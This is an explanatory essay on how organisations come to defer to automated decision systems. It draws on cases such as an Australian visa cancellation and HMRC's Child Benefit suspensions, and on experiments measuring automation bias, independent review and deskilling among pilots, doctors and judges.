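# How organisations come to depend on automated decision systems and defer to their earlier outputs

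## Delegation, deference and independent review

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person. It can be a few fixed rules, such as one that stops a payment when a form arrives late, or a language model that reads a medical file. Tax offices, immigration departments, insurers and online platforms use these systems because they process many cases quickly and apply the same rules to all of them. The systems also make mistakes, so organisations have people check them. A clerk may approve the output, a review unit may hear complaints, and sometimes a tribunal can review the case after that. These people often defer to the output, which means they accept an earlier decision because someone or something has already made it, without judging the case afresh. A review that only defers does not protect people from the system's mistakes, and outsiders can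 find it hard to distinguish from an independent review.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report on a complaint against Australia's immigration department, describes the case of "Mr D", who held a bridging visa while he waited for a decision on his protection visa application. The department refused the application, but a tribunal set the refusal aside on appeal and sent the case back. Three months later another division of the tribunal, which was dealing with his family's applications, found that it had no jurisdiction over his because the first division had already decided it. The department's records included the finding about jurisdiction but not the reason for it. Software treated the entry as proof that Mr D had never made a proper appeal and cancelled his bridging visa in October 2023. He was soon suspended from his job.

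Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Staff told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa, then rejected the application, wrongly stating that he had no undecided visa claim. They rejected his next application because the cancellation had not been revoked, though it still stood only because nobody had checked it. When he complained, they replied that they could not review a decision once it was made. His third application succeeded, but by then the family had gone more than two months without income.

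Mr D had won his tribunal case, which was an external appeal, meaning reconsideration by a body outside the organisation. His lawyer then wanted the department to carry out an internal review, in which the organisation that made the decision reconsiders it. In a fresh (de novo) review, an official would have decided the matter anew and given the cancellation no weight, and the text of the tribunal's decision would have settled it.

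### Who decides

The cancellation of Mr D's visa was full automation because the software acted without any person taking part. Where the software only recommends, a human in the loop must approve the output, or can change it, before it takes effect. Routing, where the system only picks the cases that a person will look at, is easier to miss.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used routing on Child Benefit in 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC matched claimants against airline passenger data to find families who seemed to have left the country. Staff then opened an enquiry, suspended the payment and asked for proof of residence. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, because a member of staff decided each suspension. That may be formally right, but staff opened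 more than 21,000 enquiries in six weeks and routinely suspended payment when they opened one, so in practice the data match determined whose payments stopped.

In Australia's home-care scheme for older people, an algorithm turns an assessor's answers into a funding level that the human decision-maker cannot raise or lower. Instructions that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law allow an override only towards short-term programmes or residential care, never from one ongoing home-support level to another. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that an official told a Senate inquiry that the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person.

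### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, over other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error, for which *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, gives the usual definitions. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a clerk refuses a valid claim because the system recommends refusal. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag, as when a clerk pays a false claim because no warning appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both in settings such as aviation, and notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

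Complacency is a failure of monitoring, as when a clerk never opens the file because the system has been reliable for months. Automation bias can occur even when the clerk does open the file, if he finds a tribunal ruling that contradicts the system's output and follows the output anyway. The two overlap, and researchers distinguish them in different ways. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced both to how people allocate their attention, with checking the first task they drop under a heavy workload.

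Trusting a good tool can still be reasonable. Suppose a clerk working alone gets 85 cases in 100 right and the tool gets 95. If she cannot tell which five the tool gets wrong, it is sensible to follow it every time, and her five errors are not a sign of bias. An error is a sign of bias when she disregards other evidence in front of her, such as a payslip or a court order, that points the other way. Ignoring a sound tool is also a fault. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, and false alarms often cause it.

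Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that organisations should bar staff from interfering with a system's outputs when it performs substantially better than people do, because the changes would make results worse. They also warn that an official who has legal discretion but follows an algorithm uncritically is probably acting unlawfully, because the official has given that discretion away.

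Their first argument is the best one available for Australia's home-care rule. Officials told the Senate that under the old scheme, people with similar needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. They said assessors approved 20–25% of packages at level four overall, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. An algorithm can remove that inconsistency, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found the department's administration of the system unreasonable and recommended a power to override its decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials, but the Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool. The argument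 for denying assessors an override requires the algorithm to make better decisions than they do, and whether it does remains an open question.

### How the first output shapes the review

Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later choices easier or more likely, even when they are worse. Reviews are prone to it because the first output determines what is in the file, who bears the burden of proof and which outcome is the default.

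A reviewer starts from the file. Once the cancellation was in Mr D's record, an official could decide his application by checking whether anyone had revoked the cancellation, which was much easier than checking whether it had been lawful. HMRC's airline data recorded intended trips as well as real ones, and The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes families whom HMRC suspected of emigrating because of bookings they had never used.

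The burden of proof also moved to parents. Child Benefit claimants do not normally have to reconfirm their eligibility until the child is 16. After a match, a parent had to prove residence in Britain, and those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC stopped payments before parents replied and ended the claim if no answer came. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave parents a month to answer the same question before suspending payments, so HMRC rather than the family bore the cost of delay.

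### When a review is independent

People usually mean by an independent reviewer someone in a different office. A statistical definition is more useful. Let F be the event that the first decision is wrong, and R the event that the reviewer's decision is wrong. The review is independent if the reviewer is exactly as likely to err when the first decision was wrong as when it was right:

P(R | F) = P(R | not F)

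The further the left side rises above the right, the more the reviewer is repeating the first decision's mistakes.

Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and jurors err independently, the majority verdict becomes almost certain to be correct as the jury grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all see the same evidence, and so are not independent in the sense the theorem requires. If that evidence is misleading, it can mislead all of them, even if they never confer. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who could have worked in complete isolation and still all been wrong, because they shared the same theories and the same reassuring bank balance sheets.

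Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. One reviewer gathers new evidence and catches 80 of the errors. Another rereads the same faulty record and catches 10. Each reviewer also wrongly changes 9 of the 900 correct decisions.

| Illustrative figures | Reviewer with new evidence | Reviewer who rereads the record |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Right decisions spoiled, of 900 | 9 | 9 |
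| Wrong decisions after review | 29 | 99 |
| Chance of error if the first decision was wrong | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of error if the first decision was right | 1% | 1% |

Neither reviewer is fully independent, since both do worse on cases where the original decision was wrong. The gap is 19 percentage points for the first reviewer and 89 for the second. Both count as human review, but the second reviewer went through 1,000 files and reduced the number of errors by one. An organisation that reports only how many decisions its reviewers changed would report 89 changes for the first reviewer and 19 for the second, and a manager could easily take the lower figure as a sign that the original decisions were good.

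Reviewers need to be competent as well as independent. If a system made 1,000 decisions and 100 were wrong, a reviewer who tossed a coin to uphold or reverse each one would be independent, but would on average correct 50 errors and overturn 450 sound decisions.

Real figures of this kind are scarce because someone must first establish which decisions were wrong. Mullen (2021), in *Internal Review Systems and Administrative Justice*, cites British inspectors who did this for samples of immigration refusals. Home Office reviewers had caught 10 of 20 wrong refusals in one sample and 20 of 26 among overseas applications. The samples are small, but the first rate (50%) is roughly midway between those of the two invented reviewers, and the second (77%) is close to the better reviewer's rate.

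How near a reviewer comes to independence depends in practice on six conditions: evidence, person, incentives, authority to reverse, standard of review and time.

Independent review first requires independent evidence, for the reason Dietrich and List give. In its pilot, HMRC checked payroll records for signs of a job in Britain before it contacted anyone. This check did not use the airline data, and it removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped the upfront check for the main rollout because experienced staff were not available and it thought the work too complicated for temporary ones. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. Some of that 59% may reflect a later decision to let parents confirm eligibility by telephone, which the National Audit Office thought had probably lowered the standard for confirming a claim. Still,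 when HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check, the check cleared 22% of the matches.

Who reviews a decision matters because colleagues share habits and loyalties. Mullen adopts the legal scholar Peter Cane's idea that whether a review is "internal" or "external" depends on the distance between the reviewer and the first decision-maker. British social security reviewers generally work alongside the officials whose decisions they check. Even a separate team may lack the expertise to review decisions well. The Home Office set up such a team but staffed it with junior people who had little or no experience of immigration law.

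Incentives can increase or reduce deference. HMRC measured the Child Benefit scheme by non-compliant claims and losses prevented, and set no direct target for how claimants fared. Zerilli and colleagues, however, found signs that officials use algorithms more critically when they must answer for the outcome.

A reviewer who spots an error cannot correct it without the authority to reverse the decision. Australian home-care assessors are in this position when they think the algorithm has misjudged someone. The person assessed can ask the department for an internal review. Officials told the Senate that the department had finished 181 of about 800 such reviews and changed the outcome in 24.

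The standard of review determines what a reviewer considers. In a fresh review, the reviewer asks what the right decision is, but a court on judicial review generally asks only whether the decision was lawful, so a mistaken decision can stand if it was lawful. An official with too few minutes per file can do little except agree with the first decision, while a slow review leaves that decision in force in the meantime. In July 2019, the median internal review of Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, took 69 days.

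### The case for and against internal review

Internal review exists to correct mistakes cheaply and quickly. New Zealand's guidance on designing legislation, *Will the legislation provide for a process of internal review?*, recommends it particularly where officials make many decisions that depend on facts, as with benefits, but not as a substitute for considering a right of appeal. Internal review spares people a stressful hearing and reaches some who would never go to a tribunal. Insiders are also well placed to find out why an error happened, so the organisation can change the system and reopen similar cases, which a single successful appeal rarely achieves.

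For a new Personal Independence Payment claim, the British benefits department put the cost of an internal review at £55 and its own cost of an appeal at £211, and the tribunal spent about £543 more. On those figures, compulsory review pays for itself if one review in thirteen prevents an appeal. The saving is the same whether the reviewer corrected the decision or the claimant gave up, which is a large part of why administrative lawyers distrust the arrangement.

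Since 2013 British claimants have had to go through internal review before they can appeal. Between then and March 2019, Mullen reports, reviewers changed the award in 15% of completed Personal Independence Payment reviews, while tribunals overturned the department's decision in about two thirds of the cases that reached a hearing. These rates cover different groups, because claimants appealed after only 41% of reviews, and those who did were presumably more determined or had better cases. The tribunal rate therefore does not measure the share of all decisions that were wrong. The department's explanation was that new evidence emerged at the hearing, but a parliamentary committee was unconvinced because the department offered no statistics. If the department was right, its reviewers had been deciding without the evidence that mattered, and the review failed the first of the six conditions.

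Advisers told the same committee that claimants saw the review as a hurdle and that some gave up after a second refusal. Mullen also found little sign that first decisions had improved, partly because reviewers sent little useful feedback to the officials they were correcting. He would keep internal review but have it start automatically when someone lodges an appeal, and never let it delay the hearing. Britain's Supplementary Benefit scheme worked that way in the late 1960s. In one sample from those years, officials settled 23.2% of cases by changing the decision before a hearing.

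## Experiments on people who check a machine's answer

Experimenters can count how many of a machine's errors people catch, because they either plant the errors or choose cases with known answers. They can also compare people who see the machine's answer with people who do not.

### A simulated cockpit

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong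 but that the gauges and map were always right.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong prompt for another six. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted the prompts.

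The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. It gained about eleven on the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, but lost about two on the unannounced events and four on the wrong prompts. An airline that looked only at the totals would buy the aid, and might be right to, but its pilots would be much worse at catching the aid's mistakes, which is the job a human in the loop is supposed to do. The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their failure to catch its mistakes.

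Skitka's team then tested ways to reduce these errors. They gave the task to 144 more students, some alone and some in pairs, all with the aid. Adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside each prompt, and telling students they must check every prompt made no difference to the number of errors. Only teaching students about automation bias helped. It cut the average number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. The result for pairs should worry any organisation that relies on a second signature, because the second student watched the same screen while doing multiplication problems, much as a busy colleague might countersign a file while doing other work.

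Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such an alert was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

### Risk scores for defendants

American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how such a score affects people's predictions. Their 554 participants were online workers, not judges. Each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. One group also saw an algorithm's estimate. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court or been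 arrested again.

They scored every prediction with the formula

score = 1 − (p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A confident correct prediction earns close to 1, and a confident wrong one close to 0.

| | People alone | People who saw the algorithm's estimate | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
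| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The algorithm's estimate improved people's predictions, but copying it would have improved them more. Of the 156 participants who described their method, the ten who said they followed the algorithm completely had the highest average score, and the nine who ignored it had the lowest.

Participants were also poor judges of when to depart from the algorithm's estimates. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw. They set their estimate above the algorithm's in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Nothing in this experiment supports the common defence of risk scores that a judge makes the final decision and will know when to disregard them, though trained judges might do better than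 online workers.

### Doctors who see an AI's diagnosis

Researchers have studied automation bias in healthcare more often than in any other field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had ten seconds for half of the images.

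With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. But the important question for the patient is often whether the figure is above 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires, and at that threshold switches towards the AI did slightly more harm than good. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had earlier been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side, while in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7% is a rough figure because no group did the task twice without AI, and some experts would probably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway.

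Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a person's later estimate. A common measure is the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight a person gives to advice is the change from their initial estimate to their final one, divided by the gap between their initial estimate and the advice. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' initial estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure the two weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

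Giving advice a weight of about one half is sensible when it is independent and roughly as good as one's own judgement, so these figures alone do not prove bias. It is more worrying that the AI still influenced experts when it was inaccurate, though less strongly. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts who made these switches missed the true value by an average of 28 points when rushed and 19 when not.

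Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided the two-week gap in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their 46 dermatology doctors answered each question, immediately saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

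The paper's counts are detailed enough to apply the definition of independence given earlier, with the AI's answer as the first decision and the doctor as the reviewer.

| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong before seeing the AI's answer | 171 (27%) | 44 (48%) |
| Doctor wrong after seeing it | 67 (10%) | 61 (66%) |

Even before the doctors saw the AI's answers, they were 21 percentage points more accurate on questions the AI got right than on those it got wrong, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. Seeing the AI's answers widened this gap to 56 points. The doctors' total errors fell from 215 to 128, but where the AI was wrong, their correct answers dropped from 48 to 31. Deference raised average accuracy but left more of the AI's errors uncaught. If the doctors had accepted all of the AI's answers, they would have scored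 87.5% and caught none of its errors.

When a doctor was right and the AI wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favourably.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points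 after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because no group worked without AI, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone.

Bias can look rare or common depending on the denominator. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help and adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of them, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so they adopted 10% of its errors. A hospital can fairly quote the 0.2% as its overall risk, but the 10% is more relevant for judging how well pathologists catch the AI's errors.

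Wrong answers from a machine can sharply reduce people's accuracy, even among experienced professionals. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in all. In one of them, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong AI readings of mammograms. Accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Romeo and Conti found broad agreement that professional experience is the best protection, but it is clearly only partial.

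### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. The bias is weak when a person fails to look at evidence against the output, which is close to complacency, and strong when the person decides to override that evidence.

They think the two deserve different kinds of blame. Weak bias is negligence, because the person had a duty to check and did not. Strong bias is a form of deference, in which the person treats the machine's judgement as more credible than their own because it comes from the machine. This person has failed to exercise the judgement that the job requires. In Mr D's case, an official who never opened the tribunal's decision would have been negligent, while one who read it and still relied on the database entry would have deferred. The remedies differ too, since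 showing the tribunal's decision to the second official, who had already read it, would not help.

Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. She told them how reliable each source was. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong prompts because they had not checked the instruments, rather than because they had read and discounted them.

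Jovchevski and colleagues respond by citing an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner in a game for money. Among those who had judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

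Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system's reliability warrants, however unsure the person feels. They are responding to the objection that participants were rational to defer if they doubted their own judgement and had reason to think the system was good. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy, but the AI rates her as high risk. He knows that its data include too few people with irregular incomes like hers. If he follows the AI because it has usually been right, he is biased, even if he had little confidence in his own view.

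That is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to distrust this output, but less so for Rosbach's pathologists, whom Jovchevski and colleagues also count as a case of strong bias. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. Chanda's doctors are a better example because they had written down the right answer moments before they abandoned it. But a citation that seemed to support the AI was new evidence, and a careful doctor might change her mind because of it.

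Jovchevski and colleagues do not count deference as automation bias when the person could reach contrary evidence only with unreasonable effort, or when the workload leaves no time to check. In those cases, the fault lies with whoever designed the job. They also describe deference that does not come from trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because following the tool carried less professional risk. Training them to spot errors would not change their behaviour.

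### People who resist the output

People also reject good advice. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they discount its advice even when it is more accurate than they are, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Judges seem to do something similar. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every pretrial release decision, and the scoring tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. Green and Chen report that the rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level.

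Resisting a machine's answer can be valuable. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of suspected neglect or abuse to investigate. A fault had caused the county's software to display some wrong risk scores. The screeners did not know this, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. Unlike Skitka's second crew member, they had their own information because they had taken the call.

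Having more information than an algorithm does not guarantee better decisions about when to override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Judges see things in court that no algorithm records, but about nine in ten made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining tenth did better. An organisation that gives everyone the same power to override will therefore get a few valuable overrides and many harmful ones, unless it finds out whose overrides are good.

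Other people follow advice selectively. Romeo and Conti summarise work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who asked participants in the Netherlands to decide whether to end teachers' contracts. Participants showed no general tendency to follow the algorithm, but they were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch name. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Researchers in two other studies in the review also found no automation bias and attributed their results to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes.

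Selective deference may be harder to detect in a review process than general deference. Reviewers do reject some outputs, so their records suggest that the review is working. But the errors they let through are the ones that match their prejudices, and a system trained on past decisions by similar people may well make errors of that kind.

### Which remedies work

One way to reduce deference is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this in an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and others saw it only if they asked. Two further groups saw the answer at once, one with an explanation and the other with a statement of uncertainty. When the AI was right, all five designs worked about equally well. When it was wrong, participants who had to decide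 first, wait or ask followed it less often than the other two groups. They also disliked the experience, and participants in general tended to prefer the designs under which they performed worse. Managers who choose software by asking staff what they like will therefore probably not choose the designs that reduce deference.

Later results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023), working with medical diagnoses, found that showing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy but made the AI's errors more influential. When doctors decided first, some clung to their own answer, while others became complacent about later cases after the AI had agreed with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in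 which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. They were not clearly better than the AI alone in either order.

Deciding first also does not guarantee that reviewers will keep a correct answer. The doctors in Chanda's study decided first and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. But the procedure does leave a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand, so an organisation can count how often the output changed a right answer into a wrong one. The table above required such a record.

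Explanations, though popular, have not reliably protected people from a machine's errors. An explanation that comes from the same system as the answer gives the reviewer no independent evidence. *AI Consilium* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a study of radiologists described in Romeo and Conti's review, heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas of a mammogram improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

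Warnings seem to work when they are specific. Twenty hours of general training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same kind of test on 72 doctors who had also had AI training. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy figure and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light showed them which cases needed a closer look, which a general warning cannot do. However, the errors were inserted deliberately, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

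The evidence that accountability makes people check more is fairly weak. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) studied people who used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Telling them that the AI could make errors led them to check more, and those who checked more made better decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked. Holding pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator had no significant effect either, although the pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. These results do not rule out the effect on officials that Zerilli and colleagues describe, because an experimenter's instruction is a poor substitute for having to answer to a superior, a complainant or a court.

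### From the laboratory to the office

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short sessions. Green and Chen's participants spent an average of 20 minutes on the task, and the doctors in Pakistan had little more than an hour. Nobody in these studies had used the system daily for two years, so the studies did not measure how skills fade over months. Of the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, eleven concerned healthcare and only three concerned public administration.

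The error rate is often unrealistic as well. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in one group were wrong, compared with about 2% in the lung pathology trial. A reviewer who sees one error in fifty cases gets little practice at finding them and may reasonably stop expecting any, so experiments with many planted errors could underestimate how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary work. They could also overestimate it, since doctors have less reason to be careful with an invented patient than with a real one.

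The larger difference is that experimenters usually give participants access to evidence that the machine is wrong, on a gauge or in the case notes. Organisations decide how long their reviewers have, what happens to those who disagree and what evidence they can see, as HMRC did when it dropped its payroll check. Experiments on individuals reveal little about how an organisation makes these choices, or whether it fixes the system after a reviewer finds an error.

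## Why reliance is hard to reverse

An organisation can in principle switch off an automated decision system and go back to deciding by hand, but it may no longer have people who can do the work, or may see no point in paying to keep them. Most of what its staff know about a case may also come from the system they should be checking.

### Unused skills

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants, describes how people lose the ability to take over from a machine. Engineers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the same operators to watch the controls and step in when they fail. Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly. They cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they do not practise. Stepping in is also harder than the old manual job, because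 it happens when something unusual has gone wrong. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Early automation could also look safer than it was, because its first operators had learned the work by hand and their successors would not have.

Doctors have long worried about this loss of ability, called deskilling, but have rarely measured it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The aid marks possible growths on the screen. The team compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the aid in the three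 months before it was introduced and the three months after, when the doctors were using it on other patients.

Before the aid arrived, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

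The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a seasonal change, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could only account for differences that the clinics recorded. Budzyń's team also stressed these limits, according to the science news service Scimex. If the aid did cause the fall, the doctors had more likely become less thorough in searching for growths than worse at recognising them, because three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. This is consistent with an earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, which found that doctors' eyes moved less when the aid was on.

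*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without an AI aid, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

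| Share of colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the aid, but neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it began. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors performed the procedures. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the aid's removal were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval includes a modest loss, but not one as large as Budzyń's central estimate of 0.69. However, the experienced doctors had not benefited from the aid while it was on. They may have paid it little attention, in which case it would not have weakened their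 skills.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because Budzyń measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian trial measured it afterwards. A third study complicates this explanation. Okumura and colleagues followed unaided colonoscopies for three years after doctors began using an AI aid and found no decline in detection. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring, but doctors may improve through practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

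Evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak. But the Polish comparison is the more relevant one for human reviewers in the loop, because they work while the system is running, not after its removal. A temporary loss of vigilance would be enough to weaken their review.

### When checking stops paying

An organisation can also lose its reviewers through a series of sensible decisions about money. Suppose that checking one case costs 20, that a missed error costs the organisation 500, and that reviewers catch 80% of errors. These figures are illustrative. The value of checking a case is

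value = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a missed error

and checking pays when this is more than 20.

| Illustrative situation | Error rate | Errors caught | Value of checking a case | Does checking pay at a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 10% | 80% | 40 | Yes |
| Improved system | 2% | 80% | 8 | No |
| Errors return, reviewers out of practice | 6% | 40% | 12 | No |
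| Errors return, reviewers still skilled | 6% | 80% | 24 | Yes |

At first, a manager is right to have every case checked. Once the system improves, checking loses 12 per case, so she is also right to stop. The reviewers move to other work and lose practice, and would now catch only 40% of errors. Then the law changes or a new kind of applicant appears, and the system's error rate rises to 6%. Checking would now save only 12 per case, which is less than it costs, so she doesn't resume it. If the reviewers had kept their old skill, it would have saved 24 per case, enough to justify checking again.

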